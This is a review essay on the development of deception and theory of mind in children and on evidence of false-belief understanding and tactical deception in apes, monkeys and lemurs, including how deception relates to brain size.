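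Children can also discover deception without lessons. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children who were almost three played ten rounds of a hiding game on each of ten days. Most did not try to deceive at first, but worked out how within a few sessions and then did so consistently. Gail Heyman, one of the researchers, writes that a few worked it out on the first day and others were still losing on the last. The children who learned fastest had the highest scores in theory of mind and self-control. The game rewarded deception without teaching anything about beliefs. That was enough for most of these children to learn to deceive, but not for those who scored low on both abilities.

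Ding and colleagues later reversed their experiment. Another 42 children, aged about three years and four months, who did not deceive at first, played a hiding game with an adult on four consecutive days. The researchers taught only one group how to mislead the adult. That group improved in theory of mind and self-control, and the other did not, according to Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*. Wang and colleagues suspect the improvement was a short-lived effect of practice, because the children took the final tests only a day after the training.

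The effect of such training can also wear off in older children. In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had not told a polite lie about a disappointing present. Some of them attended four weekly classes on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes. Two weeks later they were more likely than a control group to tell a polite lie, but after six months the difference was gone.

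### Is mind reading taught or innate?

Training might create an understanding of belief, or it might only help children use one they already have. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued in 2014 that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print. On their view, infants inherit some simpler ways of anticipating what others will do, but children learn explicit concepts of mental states from their culture, as adults talk with them about what people want and think.

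The deaf adults in Nicaragua fit this account well. So does a 2005 study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins, in which Claire Hughes and colleagues found that differences in environment explained most of the variation in theory of mind. In Samoa, where people are reluctant to speculate aloud about what others are thinking, Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble found that most children did not pass a false-belief test until about age eight.

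Nativists such as Alan Leslie and Renée Baillargeon hold that humans have an innate capacity to represent beliefs, and that language and practice help children express it. Their main evidence is that infants seem to expect people to act on false beliefs long before anyone could have taught them to. They can also argue that six short sessions seem too few to build a new concept from nothing. Autism is another argument for their view, because many autistic children hear plenty of talk about minds and still fail the Sally test at an age when others pass.

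Defenders of the cultural account can answer each of these points. Many of the infant results have not replicated, and behaviour rules could explain some of the others. A three-year-old who has already heard a lot of talk about wanting and knowing would be expected to learn quickly. In an experiment that Zimmer includes, toddlers of 27 months looked in ways that suggested they already distinguished "know" from "think". As for autism, genes can make a taught skill harder to learn even if the skill is not innate. Dyslexia, for example, runs in families, but nobody thinks that evolution produced a special capacity for reading.

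The Nicaraguan signers also present a difficulty for the cultural account. The younger signers acquired signs for knowing and thinking, although they learned the language from older signers who had few. If children can get such concepts only from people who already have them, it is unclear where the younger signers got theirs. Hearing Nicaraguans had the concepts but shared no full language with these children. The signers may have worked out part of the idea for themselves once their language was good enough to discuss it.

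Overall, the evidence favours Heyes and Frith on explicit false-belief understanding, at least on the claim that it depends heavily on language. Homesigners are the hardest case for a nativist to explain, since an innate concept of belief should have become evident over decades of ordinary social life. The nativist view is more plausible for simpler abilities, such as working out what someone else can see, which homesigners manage without a conventional language.

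### A large brain before and after

Between the ages of three and four, children go from consistently wrong answers to mostly right ones on false-belief questions, while their brains grow by about 5%. Adults in Nicaragua made a similar change with no brain growth. A brain of full human size is therefore not enough for explicit false-belief understanding, even with twenty years of watching other people. With brain size fixed, the right kind of experience has a large effect on false-belief understanding, as a reward for deceiving does on lying.

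These findings don't show that a small brain would be enough. Every participant had tens of billions of neurons, both before and after the change, and learning a language may itself require a large brain. The children who were given six training sessions already had about 12,000 waking hours of experience, plus whatever they had inherited through evolution. A brain a tenth of the size might learn nothing from the same lessons, or it might just need different lessons. Researchers have to test animals with smaller brains to find out how small a brain can be and still be enough.

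## What do apes and monkeys know about other minds?

Great apes and monkeys keep track of what others can see and have seen. It is less clear whether any of them understands that someone can be wrong. Apes failed the early false-belief tests, in which they had to choose between hiding places to win food. Since 2016 they have passed some newer tests that measure where they look or how they help. Macaques have failed most such tests, but in one experiment eight monkeys looked where a mistaken person would search.

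### Competing for food

Many early experiments tested what primates understand about seeing by having them interact with a helpful human, and the primates did poorly. *Japanese Macaques’ (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective* reports that primates in these experiments responded to the direction of a person's body and face but took little notice of the eyes. Critics thought the tests were unnatural because primates usually compete over food, so Brian Hare and colleagues made chimpanzees compete for food in their experiments.

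In a 2000 experiment, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other from separate rooms, with two pieces of food between them. Both could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other, which was hidden from the dominant by a barrier. A dominant chimpanzee usually takes any food it can see, so a subordinate that understands what its rival sees should go for the hidden piece. The subordinates strongly preferred the hidden piece. Some researchers disputed the result, but others replicated it with better controls, according to *Vicarious representation*.

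A year later, Hare and colleagues tested whether subordinates take account of what a dominant knows. This time barriers hid all the food from the dominant, which had watched the experimenter put it there in some trials but not in others. Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant had not watched. They also did better when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not, so they seem to have remembered which rival had seen what. A behaviour rule such as "leave food alone if this rival was facing it earlier" would produce the same choices, but following it would still require remembering particular individuals.

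### Failures on false belief

A chimpanzee could notice that a rival missed something without working out what the rival now believes. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested for this in 2008 with a game described in *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?* (Horschler, Santos and MacLean, 2019). Two chimpanzees, a subject and a competitor, watched an experimenter hide good food in one of three buckets. Then, while only the subject could see, the experimenter either moved the food to another bucket or lifted it and put it back in the same one. The competitor chose a bucket first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then gamble on a bucket or take a poorer but certain reward.

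If the food has moved, the competitor should go to the old bucket and leave the food behind, so the subject should gamble. If the experimenter only lifted it, the competitor is still right about where it is and will probably have taken it, so the subject should play safe. The chimpanzees gambled more in both cases than when the competitor had seen everything. Unlike six-year-old children, they did not distinguish between a competitor who was wrong and one who had missed something unimportant.

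Carla Krachun and colleagues (2009) had a human competitor watch a reward go into one of two containers. The experimenter swapped the containers while he was out of the room or had his back turned, and he then reached for the wrong one. Five-year-olds understood that the reward must be in the other container and chose it, but chimpanzees and bonobos did not. In the version where he left the room, the apes did look at the correct container more often when he was mistaken than when he was right, which hinted that their choices might not reveal everything they understood.

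Apes may have failed the tests partly because they badly wanted the food and could not resist their first impulse. If so, the tests measured self-control as well as theory of mind. Krupenye and Call point out that nobody knows whether theory of mind depends on self-control and memory or is only enhanced by them.

### Looking ahead to a mistaken search

For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues adapted the anticipatory looking test that Southgate and colleagues had designed for two-year-olds. This removed the need for the apes to make a choice, and the reward for choosing correctly. The researchers tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched short films. To hold their attention, the films showed fights between a man and "King Kong", an apelike character the apes had never seen before.

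Experiment one went as follows:

1. In two introductory films, Kong hid in one of two large haystacks and then, in the second film, in the other. The man watched each time and went to the right haystack. These films showed that Kong could be in either place and that the man was after him.
2. In the test film, the man again saw Kong hide in a haystack.
3. Kong then moved to the other haystack. Some apes saw a version in which the man watched this move, and the others saw one in which he had already left through a door.
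4. With the man away, Kong ran off altogether, so neither haystack was the right answer.
5. The man came back and walked towards the middle, without looking or turning to either side. For four and a half seconds, the eye tracker recorded which haystack the ape looked at first. The film ended before he reached either one.

The two versions match the "last box" and "first box" versions of the children's films. An ape that always looks at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would be wrong in one version.

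Experiment two had the same structure, but this time Kong stole a stone from the man and hid it under one of two boxes, and the man reached out between them. All but one of the 30 apes had also been in experiment one. The table counts the apes by where they looked first.

| | Where the man believed the target to be | The other place |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment one, "last box" version | 10 | 4 |
| Experiment one, "first box" version | 10 | 6 |
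| Experiment two, "last box" version | 8 | 2 |
| Experiment two, "first box" version | 9 | 3 |

In experiment one, ten apes looked at neither haystack. Of the 30 that looked at either, 20 looked first at the one where the man falsely believed Kong to be. If apes looked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten (P = 0.098), so this result is weak evidence on its own. In experiment two, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct place, which would happen by chance about one time in sixty (P = 0.016). The 29 apes that took part in both experiments looked at the correct place significantly more often than at the other across the two (P = 0.001), and the three species did not differ detectably.

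Krupenye and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. The apes had followed each of Kong's movements, so they had not just missed the second move and assumed he was still in the old place. They also looked at one particular wrong place, so they were not just expecting the man to make some mistake or other. Cecilia Heyes suggested that the movements on the screen might have drawn the apes' gaze without the apes thinking about the man. Krupenye's team then repeated the test with inanimate objects instead of characters, and the apes no longer showed a significant preference for the correct side.

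The film experiments could not rule out that apes follow a simpler rule, "agents search for an object where they last saw it". An ape using this rule would look at the right place in every film. It would have to remember what the man saw and use that to predict his actions even after the facts had changed, which is much of what people mean by attributing a belief. But it might not understand that the man could be wrong about anything else, such as what an object is.

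### A barrier that apes had looked through

Heyes designed the goggles test for this kind of problem. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, combined it with the films. They first showed 47 apes a white cloth barrier for about five minutes, moving food and other objects behind it. The cloth was opaque for 23 of the apes. For the other 24 it was a mesh they could see through from close up, although the two barriers looked the same from a distance.

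The next day, all the apes saw the same film. Kong hid an object under one of two boxes, and the man then ducked behind the same kind of barrier with only his legs showing. Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. Apes that had been unable to see through the cloth should think that the man missed this and believes the object is still in the first box, while apes that had seen through it should think he knows the object is gone.

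Thirty apes looked at either box while the man reached out. Those that knew the barrier as opaque spent more of their looking time on the first box than those that knew it as see-through (P = 0.033), which showed no preference. All the apes saw the same film, and none had ever watched another individual use such a barrier, so the man's actions cannot explain the difference.

But their first looks did not show it. Seven of 13 apes in the opaque group looked first at the correct box, compared with 6 of 17 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. First looks had been the main evidence in the 2016 experiments. Kano and colleagues argue that looking time is steadier because it covers the whole six seconds, and looking time in the earlier films had also favoured the correct place. They also left out data from an earlier black barrier, which frightened one chimpanzee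 and was hard to see through even in its transparent form. These decisions are reasonable, but with 30 apes and a P value of 0.033, they make the result less secure.

A sceptic can also extend the rule to "agents search where they last had an unobstructed line of sight to the object". The ape would then have learned when cloth blocks a line of sight, but nothing about the experience of seeing. In a separate experiment, Robert Lurz and colleagues used mirrors to test whether apes understand seeing or only track lines of sight, since a person can see an ape in a mirror without facing it. Their results favoured an understanding of seeing. The extended rule also requires an ape to apply what it learned from its own viewpoint to someone else's, so it is no longer obviously simpler than a theory of mind.

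### Helping someone who is mistaken

Apes that look at the right place may still be unable to use what they understand. To test this, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, gave 34 apes at Leipzig Zoo a helping test that some of the same researchers had devised for infants. The apes first learned to unlock two boxes. As in the infant version, an assistant then moved a man's object from one box to the other, either while he watched or while he was out of the room. The man then tried to open the empty box, failed, and pushed both boxes towards the ape. The ape got a grape whichever box it unlocked.

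The apes unlocked the box with the object in 76.5% of trials when the man had missed the move, as though they understood that he wanted it, and in 53.1% when he had watched the move, a significant difference. An adult human would also infer that a man who knows the box is empty must want it open for some reason, but the apes chose between the boxes at random when he had watched the move, as sixteen-month-old infants had.

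The apes might have understood only that the man didn't know where the object was, and might help anyone in that position. A second study tested this with 29 of the apes. In one condition, the man wrongly believed that the object was in the box he was tugging at. In the other, he had left the room before anyone put the object in a box, so he had no particular belief about which box it was in. The apes unlocked the box containing the object in 72% of trials when he had a false belief and 50% when he had none.

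This is the best evidence that apes can act on something like a false belief. The "last saw it" rule can still explain the result if the ape also assumes that a person tugging at a place wants what they last saw there. In the first study, the assistant also acted furtively and glanced at the door while moving the object, but only in the false-belief condition, which may have made the new hiding place more memorable.

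### Bonobos that point for an ignorant partner

An ape could act on somebody's ignorance by telling them what they don't know. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) describes an experiment with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each sat across a table from an experimenter and watched a second experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A barrier stood in front of the first experimenter, and on some trials it had a window that let him see the cup. With the barrier gone, he looked over the cups for ten seconds and asked aloud where the food was, whether or not he knew. If he found the food, the bonobo got it.

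Each bonobo had 24 trials with a partner who knew where the food was and 24 with a partner who did not. The odds that a bonobo would point were about three and a half times as high when the partner was ignorant, although the data are compatible with anything from one and a half to eight times. The bonobos also pointed about a second and a half sooner for an ignorant partner. They nearly always pointed to the right cup, so they could keep the food's location in mind while responding to a partner who did not know it. In a control experiment, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, so he was not just reaching for the food.

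Two published letters dispute what this shows. In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) compare the bonobo to a prisoner who sees a stranger walk past the window and points to a key outside. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but points because it is a good way to get the key. Similarly, a bonobo might recognise when its partner is aware of the food and so needs no help, but form no view about his mind in the other trials. Royka and Santos propose tests to distinguish this from understanding ignorance. For instance, an animal that understands ignorance should expect an ignorant person to look for information, and should be surprised if he finds food at the first attempt among fifty hiding places.

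*Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) objects that the bonobos may have learned when pointing helps them get food. Before and between the tests, they had many practice trials in which the partner watched the hiding and always found the food without help. The trials with a knowledgeable partner looked very similar, so the bonobos may have carried on not pointing. With the opaque barrier, a bonobo that did not point would get food only about one time in three. Tauzin and colleagues had also tested larger groups on tasks they could not have practised. Apes did not adapt their pointing to what a partner knew in a 2020 study, but infants did in a separate study in 2024.

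In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) concede that their experiment alone cannot rule out the first objection. They prefer the explanation that the bonobos predicted their partner would probably fail, because other experiments suggest that apes can represent beliefs that differ from reality. They had reported in the original paper that they found no sign of learning, and had explained the 2020 result by arguing that apes need to be proficient at pointing and to expect help from an informed partner. This does not fully answer Tauzin, since the bonobos could have learned what they needed before the test trials began.

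A 2012 field study by Catherine Crockford and colleagues provides some support from outside the laboratory. Wild chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when group members nearby did not know about it. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) reports that Kanzi could identify where pretend objects were, such as imaginary juice that an experimenter had "poured". An ape that can do this can represent something that it knows is not there, a more basic ability that is also needed to represent a false belief. But Kanzi had spent decades learning to communicate with people through symbols, so he may not be typical of bonobos.

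### Do monkeys only track awareness?

Royka and Santos's objection comes from a more general theory that Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed in 2016. They suggested that non-human primates represent "awareness relations", which link another individual to a fact that the observer also takes to be true. While the relation holds, the primate expects the other individual to act on the fact. If the fact changes out of the other's sight, the relation ends and the primate expects nothing in particular. A person who sees that somebody is ignorant, by contrast, expects them to guess, search or ask.

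Much of the evidence comes from rhesus macaques that roam freely on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. Experimenters there measure looking time, as others do with infants, and take longer looks as a sign of surprise. Yale Scientific describes a 2011 experiment in which a person watched a lemon roll into one box, and then a screen covered the person's face while the lemon rolled into a second box. The monkeys looked equally long whichever box the person reached into. They seemed to know where a person who had seen everything would reach, but to have no expectation when the person was mistaken.

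Horschler, Santos and MacLean tested a more surprising prediction: if any movement of the object breaks the relation, monkeys should lose their expectation about where the person will reach, even when the object returns to the same place and the person is still right about its location. They showed 144 macaques a person watching a plastic lemon slide into one of two boxes. While the person's view was blocked, either the lemon slid out and straight back in, or the box opened and shut with the lemon motionless inside. The person then reached into one of the boxes.

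| Average looking time | Person reaches into the correct box | Person reaches into the wrong box |
|---|---|---|
| The box moved | 2.3 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| The lemon moved and came back | 3.6 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The monkeys expected the person to reach correctly after the box had moved, but not after the lemon had. A monkey that represented the person's belief should have expected a correct reach in both cases, because the belief was true in both. Horschler and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 199 monkeys. Kaminski's chimpanzees behaved similarly, treating a competitor as uninformed after the experimenter had merely lifted the food and put it back.

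Equal looking times could also mean that the monkeys thought both boxes were likely, rather than that they had no expectation. To test this, Royka, Horschler and colleagues, in *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, added a third box behind a partition, where the fruit had never been. A monkey that expected the mistaken person to reach into one of the original two boxes should be surprised if he reached into the third. In two studies with 269 monkeys, the monkeys showed no sign of surprise, even when the person had just seen that the third box was empty. In a further study with 150 monkeys, the person saw every movement of the fruit. These monkeys looked longer when he reached into either of the wrong boxes, so the arrangement itself had not confused them.

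The main evidence on the other side comes from Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others’ False-Belief-Driven Actions*. They showed eight Japanese macaques films much like those for the apes, with three different stories, and mainly used the harder "first box" version. The monkeys tended to look first at where the actor wrongly believed the target was (P = 0.022), and looked there longer.

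The researchers then silenced part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that is active when people think about other minds. They used a virus to give neurons there a receptor that shuts them down when a particular drug is present. In five monkeys with the receptor, the preference for the correct place disappeared after they were injected with the drug. It remained if they got salt water instead, or if they got the drug before they had the receptor. With these neurons silenced, the monkeys could still follow moving things and remember where something was hidden, so they had lost something more specific than attention or memory. The experiment doesn't show whether they had lost the ability to represent a belief or to use a rule about where people last saw things.

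Royka and colleagues suggest that anticipatory looks may reflect where a monkey's attention goes rather than a prediction. That could reconcile the two sets of results, and would also apply to the looking tests with apes. But something has to draw attention to one box rather than the other. If the monkeys look where the actor last saw the object, they must have kept some record of what he saw, whereas the awareness account holds that they drop it once the facts change. Hayashi and colleagues' results are therefore a real problem for the strict version of the account, although they come from only eight laboratory monkeys, while the evidence on the other side comes from several hundred on Cayo Santiago.

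### How secure is each level?

There is good evidence that both apes and macaques track what others see and have seen. It comes from competition for food, looking times and other methods, with samples of a hundred or more in the macaques. The animals could instead be following rules about others' behaviour, but that explanation needs more rules for each new method. Tracking what a rival sees could let an ape or a monkey take food while the rival isn't looking, without representing any false belief.

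There is only suggestive evidence that apes understand ignorance as more than the mere absence of awareness. The clearest controlled experiment tested only three bonobos, and their pointing has another possible explanation, because an ape that expects nothing in particular of its partner would also point. For macaques, the evidence is against such an understanding.

Apes probably have some ability to anticipate what a mistaken individual will do, because tests of looking and tests of helping both gave positive results, and the two measures have different weaknesses. All the tests involved a mistake about where something was. Kano and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether apes can predict the actions of someone who is mistaken about what an object is, which would be the best way to tell whether apes track beliefs or keep a simpler record of where somebody last saw a thing.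 False-belief understanding is unproven in macaques.

The three ape studies are also only partly independent. Few laboratories can test apes, so the same animals were often reused. Of the 34 apes in the helping experiment, 20 later watched the Kong films, and most of those in the barrier experiment had seen the earlier films too. Josep Call worked on all three studies, and four other researchers worked on two of them. But some of these researchers had also published the earlier failures, so they had not found only what they hoped for.

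The failed replications with infants are a more serious reason for caution, because both the films and the helping task were adapted from infant tests. The infant results, too, looked consistent at first and came from small samples. Yet children and adults mostly fail the "first box" version of the films, while 19 of the apes' 28 first looks were correct. Kano and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely than apes to keep looking at the place where the object last was, and that exciting stories keep apes focused on what the man will do. The test could therefore work better with apes than with people. But the effect in apes could also shrink in larger samples, as it did in infants. To settle this, a different team would have to repeat the experiments with new apes.

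## Do primates with larger brains deceive more?

Field researchers have reported more deception in primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that has grown most in monkeys and apes. No other animal evidence links deception so directly to scale. But the link comes from anecdotes about 18 species. In a later analysis of 24 species, the number of ways a species cooperates predicted deception, but neocortex size did not.

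### A catalogue of anecdotes

Most primates live among familiar companions who would soon learn to ignore a repeated trick. Deception is therefore rare, and any one researcher sees only a few cases. To pool these cases, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten sent 115 primatologists their definition of tactical deception, with examples, and asked for matching records. They sorted the 75 records they received by what the deceiver achieved. Some animals hid something, distracted a rival, or gave a misleading impression of their own intentions. Others used a third animal to manipulate the target, or deflected the target onto it.

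In one record, from the primatologist Hans Kummer, a female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes moving about two metres, while staying seated, until she was behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, which the leader of her group often did not tolerate. From where he was resting, the leader could see her tail, her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male, who sat bent over.

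Whiten and Byrne kept all 75 records, including some in which they doubted that the animal meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived, because they wanted to collect widely first and debate the doubtful cases later. Many records also lacked the details that would show what the animal understood. For example, a courting chimpanzee covered his erection with his hands when an older male came round a corner. He may have considered what the other male could see, or he may just have learned to cover himself when a rival appears.

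The number of records also depends on how much people have watched a species. A species with ten records from a hundred studies has the same observed rate as one with a single record from ten studies. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), Byrne and Whiten adjusted an enlarged catalogue for how much each species had been studied. Baboons, and especially chimpanzees and bonobos, still had disproportionately many records, while lemurs and their close relatives had none. The adjustment cannot remove differences between observers, and Whiten and Byrne wondered whether chimpanzees attract scientists who are keen to find cleverness.

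### Neocortex size and deception rate

Byrne and Nadia Corp compared the catalogue with brain measurements in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). According to the science writer Carl Zimmer's *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004), they used 18 species from all the major branches of the primates. They counted only deception by free-ranging animals. After they corrected for how much each species had been studied, neocortex volume predicted deception rate well. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect.

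An animal with more companions has more chances to deceive, so the result for group size suggests that opportunity is not the whole explanation. Byrne's explanation, in the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), is that a deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, including who is related to whom and how they have treated each other. He thinks this learning depends mainly on the neocortex. If he is right, a larger neocortex could make deception more common without giving the animal any better idea of what others believe.

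Eighteen species is a small sample, and related species resemble each other, so they are not fully independent data points. Chimpanzees have a large neocortex, but they also live long and form alliances, and researchers have studied them closely for decades. A correlation across species cannot by itself show which of these matters.

### Why cooperation might favour deception

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, began with the question of when deception pays. In their model, animals meet repeatedly in pairs, and one that cooperates pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*. The population can contain three types:

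- Conditional cooperators help partners who cooperate and try to refuse everybody else.
- Honest defectors never help and do not hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay a cost *d* to conceal this, for example by waiting until nobody is watching.

Cooperators make mistakes, and help an honest defector in a proportion *s* of encounters. They also fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*. A deceiver therefore gets help from cooperators in a proportion *q* + *s* − *qs* of encounters. In a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, a cooperator earns *b* − *c* per round, so deceivers spread if

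*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*

McNally and Jackson illustrate this with *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, which gives a cooperator a payoff of 1 per round. If concealment works 80% of the time, a deceiver gets help in 84% of encounters and has a payoff of 1.26 − *d*, where *d* is the payoff lost by concealing. Deceiving is then better than cooperating if *d* is less than 0.26. If concealment works only half the time, the deceiver's payoff is 0.9 − *d*, which is always lower than the cooperator's.

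Once successful deceivers have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit but still bear the burden of concealment. Honest defectors, who don't have that burden, take over, and deception disappears along with cooperation.

Deception lasts only if it works less well as it spreads, perhaps because cooperators get better at spotting it. In the simplest version, McNally and Jackson set *q* equal to the share of the population that does not deceive. Deception then goes from almost always succeeding when it is rare to almost always failing when nearly everyone deceives. With a concealment cost of 0.2 and the other values as before, their equations give a stable mixture of about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers.

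The model does not include brain size. A larger brain could matter only by making concealment more successful or more demanding. Deception in the model arises from the presence of cooperators worth exploiting, which is a pressure in the sense used here.

### Cooperation against brain size

The model implies that a species with more forms of cooperation should deceive more, since each form is another opportunity to cheat. To test this, McNally and Jackson added newer reports to Byrne and Whiten's catalogue. They gave a species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food, and caring for the young of others. They had full data for 24 species, including four apes and three prosimians, the group that includes lemurs. Their analysis adjusted for how closely the species are related and for the number of research papers on each. It also included the neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex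 divided by that of the rest of the brain.

The table gives the estimated effects on the logarithm of the deception rate, with their standard errors.

| | Free-ranging animals only | Captive animals included |
|---|---|---|
| One more cooperative behaviour | 0.96 ± 0.34 (P = 0.010) | 0.72 ± 0.23 (P = 0.005) |
| One unit of neocortex ratio | 0.83 ± 0.63 (P = 0.20) | −0.04 ± 0.43 (P = 0.93) |

Species that were more cooperative deceived more in both data sets, while the effect of neocortex ratio was not significant in either. McNally and Jackson reached the same conclusions when they used neocortex volume instead of the ratio.

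This weakens Byrne and Corp's finding but doesn't refute it. Among free-ranging animals, the estimated effect of the neocortex is still positive, but the interval of two standard errors on either side runs from about −0.4 to 2.1. The data are therefore consistent with both a large effect and no effect.

The cooperation score has weaknesses too. A species gets the same point whether it shares food daily or almost never, and the more researchers watch a species, the more likely they are to see it share food at least once. Forming coalitions may also require social memory that a large neocortex supports, in which case the score would partly measure brainpower. McNally and Jackson call their comparison initial support for the model and warn that almost all the deception data are anecdotal.

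### Lemurs, where group size and brain size come apart

Studying lemurs would help separate the effects of brain size and social life, which adding more variables to an analysis of the same two dozen species will not do. In monkeys and apes, species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains for their bodies, but in lemurs group size and relative brain size vary independently.

MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested ten lemurs from each of six species. Each lemur could try to take food from in front of either of two people, only one of whom could see the food. That person would snatch it away if the lemur approached. In some trials the other person had her back turned, in others she faced sideways with the food behind her head, and in others she wore a band over her eyes while the person who could see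 wore one over her mouth.

The lemurs chose correctly in 67.5% of trials when one person had her back turned and in 62% when the difference was which way the two people faced. With the headbands, they chose at random. Ring-tailed lemurs, which live in groups averaging about 16, were right in 75% of all trials, compared with 48% for ruffed lemurs, which live in groups of about five. Across the six species, group size predicted the scores (P = 0.03). Brain size did not, with or without adjustment for body size, and the trend was for larger-brained species to do worse. Group size did not predict success in a non-social test, reaching around a transparent cylinder to get food, so the species from large groups were not simply better at tests.

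The study compared only six species, and much of the pattern depends on the ring-tailed lemurs. Without them, group size predicted performance only in the trials where one person had her back turned. The lemurs in the study also tended to live in groups typical of their species, so the ring-tailed lemurs may have had more practice at stealing food behind others' backs. Whether the advantage came from evolution or practice matters little for the question of scale, since both are pressures rather than differences in brain size.

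The experiment also shows how much the catalogue can miss. The catalogue contains no record of deception by lemurs, yet some lemurs take food when a competitor cannot see them. Taking unguarded food is not necessarily deception. The lemurs may need only a rule about which way the competitor's body is facing, but such a rule is enough for simple concealment.

### The social brain hypothesis and its critics

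The catalogue was part of a larger argument about why primates have large brains. According to the social brain hypothesis, which Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s, primates evolved large brains to keep track of companions, allies and rivals. Dunbar's main evidence was that species living in larger groups have a higher neocortex ratio. Byrne and Whiten's "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis is similar but puts more weight on manipulation.

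Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham challenged this in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), a study of more than 140 species. After they adjusted for body size and ancestry, fruit-eating primates had larger brains than leaf-eating ones, and neither group size nor mating system explained the differences. DeCasien suggests in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that eating fruit takes more intelligence because fruit is scattered in space and time and often has a protective skin. Fruit also supplies more of the energy a large brain uses.

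Other researchers soon found that the answer depends on the method. Body size accounts for over 90% of the differences in brain size between primate species, which leaves less than 10% for the competing theories to explain. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, tested every combination of six possible explanations on 40 species, so each explanation appeared in 32 models of whole-brain size and 32 of neocortex size. Fruit in the diet was a significant predictor of whole-brain size in 26 of its 32 models but never of neocortex size. The number of females in a group was significant in all 32 models of neocortex size but in only four of whole-brain size.

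Wartel and colleagues could also reverse both of DeCasien's results. The effect of fruit was no longer significant when they used updated diet data, and the effect of group size became significant when they used different brain data. They concluded that existing data do not justify favouring any of the explanations they tested.

*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used a model in which brains take time to adapt to a new way of life. Across 128 species, diet and social life together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Leaf-eaters had smaller brains, perhaps because a large gut uses energy that a larger brain would need. Species with complex mating systems had larger brains, but species that live in larger groups, surprisingly, had slightly smaller ones.

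Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life and cognition consistently correlate with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Dunbar has a stake in the hypothesis, but the pattern largely agrees with Wartel's results. The absolute measures are the relevant ones for a comparison with artificial networks, because a network has no body.

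The dispute also affects how to interpret the correlation between neocortex size and deception. If brains grew because fruit was hard to find, deception could be a by-product of general intelligence, which would suggest that scale leads to deception wherever there are companions to deceive. But if social competition drove brain growth, that competition would also have favoured deception directly, and the correlation would be much weaker evidence of the effect of scale alone.

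### Simple and elaborate deception

Deception rates count simple and elaborate tricks equally, but brain size might matter more for the kind of deception than for how often it happens. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, distinguish three kinds: deception that an animal could learn from its consequences, deception that takes account of what others can see, and deception that manipulates what others know. They think most of the evidence from monkeys fits the first and simplest kind, which even cleaner fish seem to manage.

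Their own study was of rhesus and long-tailed macaques, whose dominant males often attack others for mating. The researchers put screens in the monkeys' outdoor enclosures and moved most of them daily so that the monkeys could not learn to use a particular spot. Of 965 sexual interactions that did not involve the dominant male, only 14 took place near a screen, and the pair was on the side he couldn't see in just 6 of these. One group had a much larger screen for a month and used it once. Instead, the monkeys moved away from the dominant male. All nine non-dominant rhesus males were farther from him when mating than they usually were.

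A monkey can learn to keep its distance without considering what anyone sees, because attacks are less common far from the dominant male. But the study doesn't show that macaques can't take account of what others see. A rival can walk around a screen, so keeping away may be safer than hiding behind it. In other experiments macaques do take account of what people see, and Kummer's baboon seemed to use her rock as a screen.

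Chimpanzees have hidden themselves more deliberately. In a 2006 experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, eight chimpanzees competed for food with a human who would move it out of reach if he saw them coming. From their first trials they preferred a route hidden from his view, and they sometimes took a detour to reach it. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues treat such a detour as a sign of the most demanding kind of deception, because it can conceal the intention to hide. Also in 2006, Alicia Melis and colleagues found that chimpanzees would rather reach for food through an opaque tunnel than a clear one, and a silent tunnel than a noisy one.

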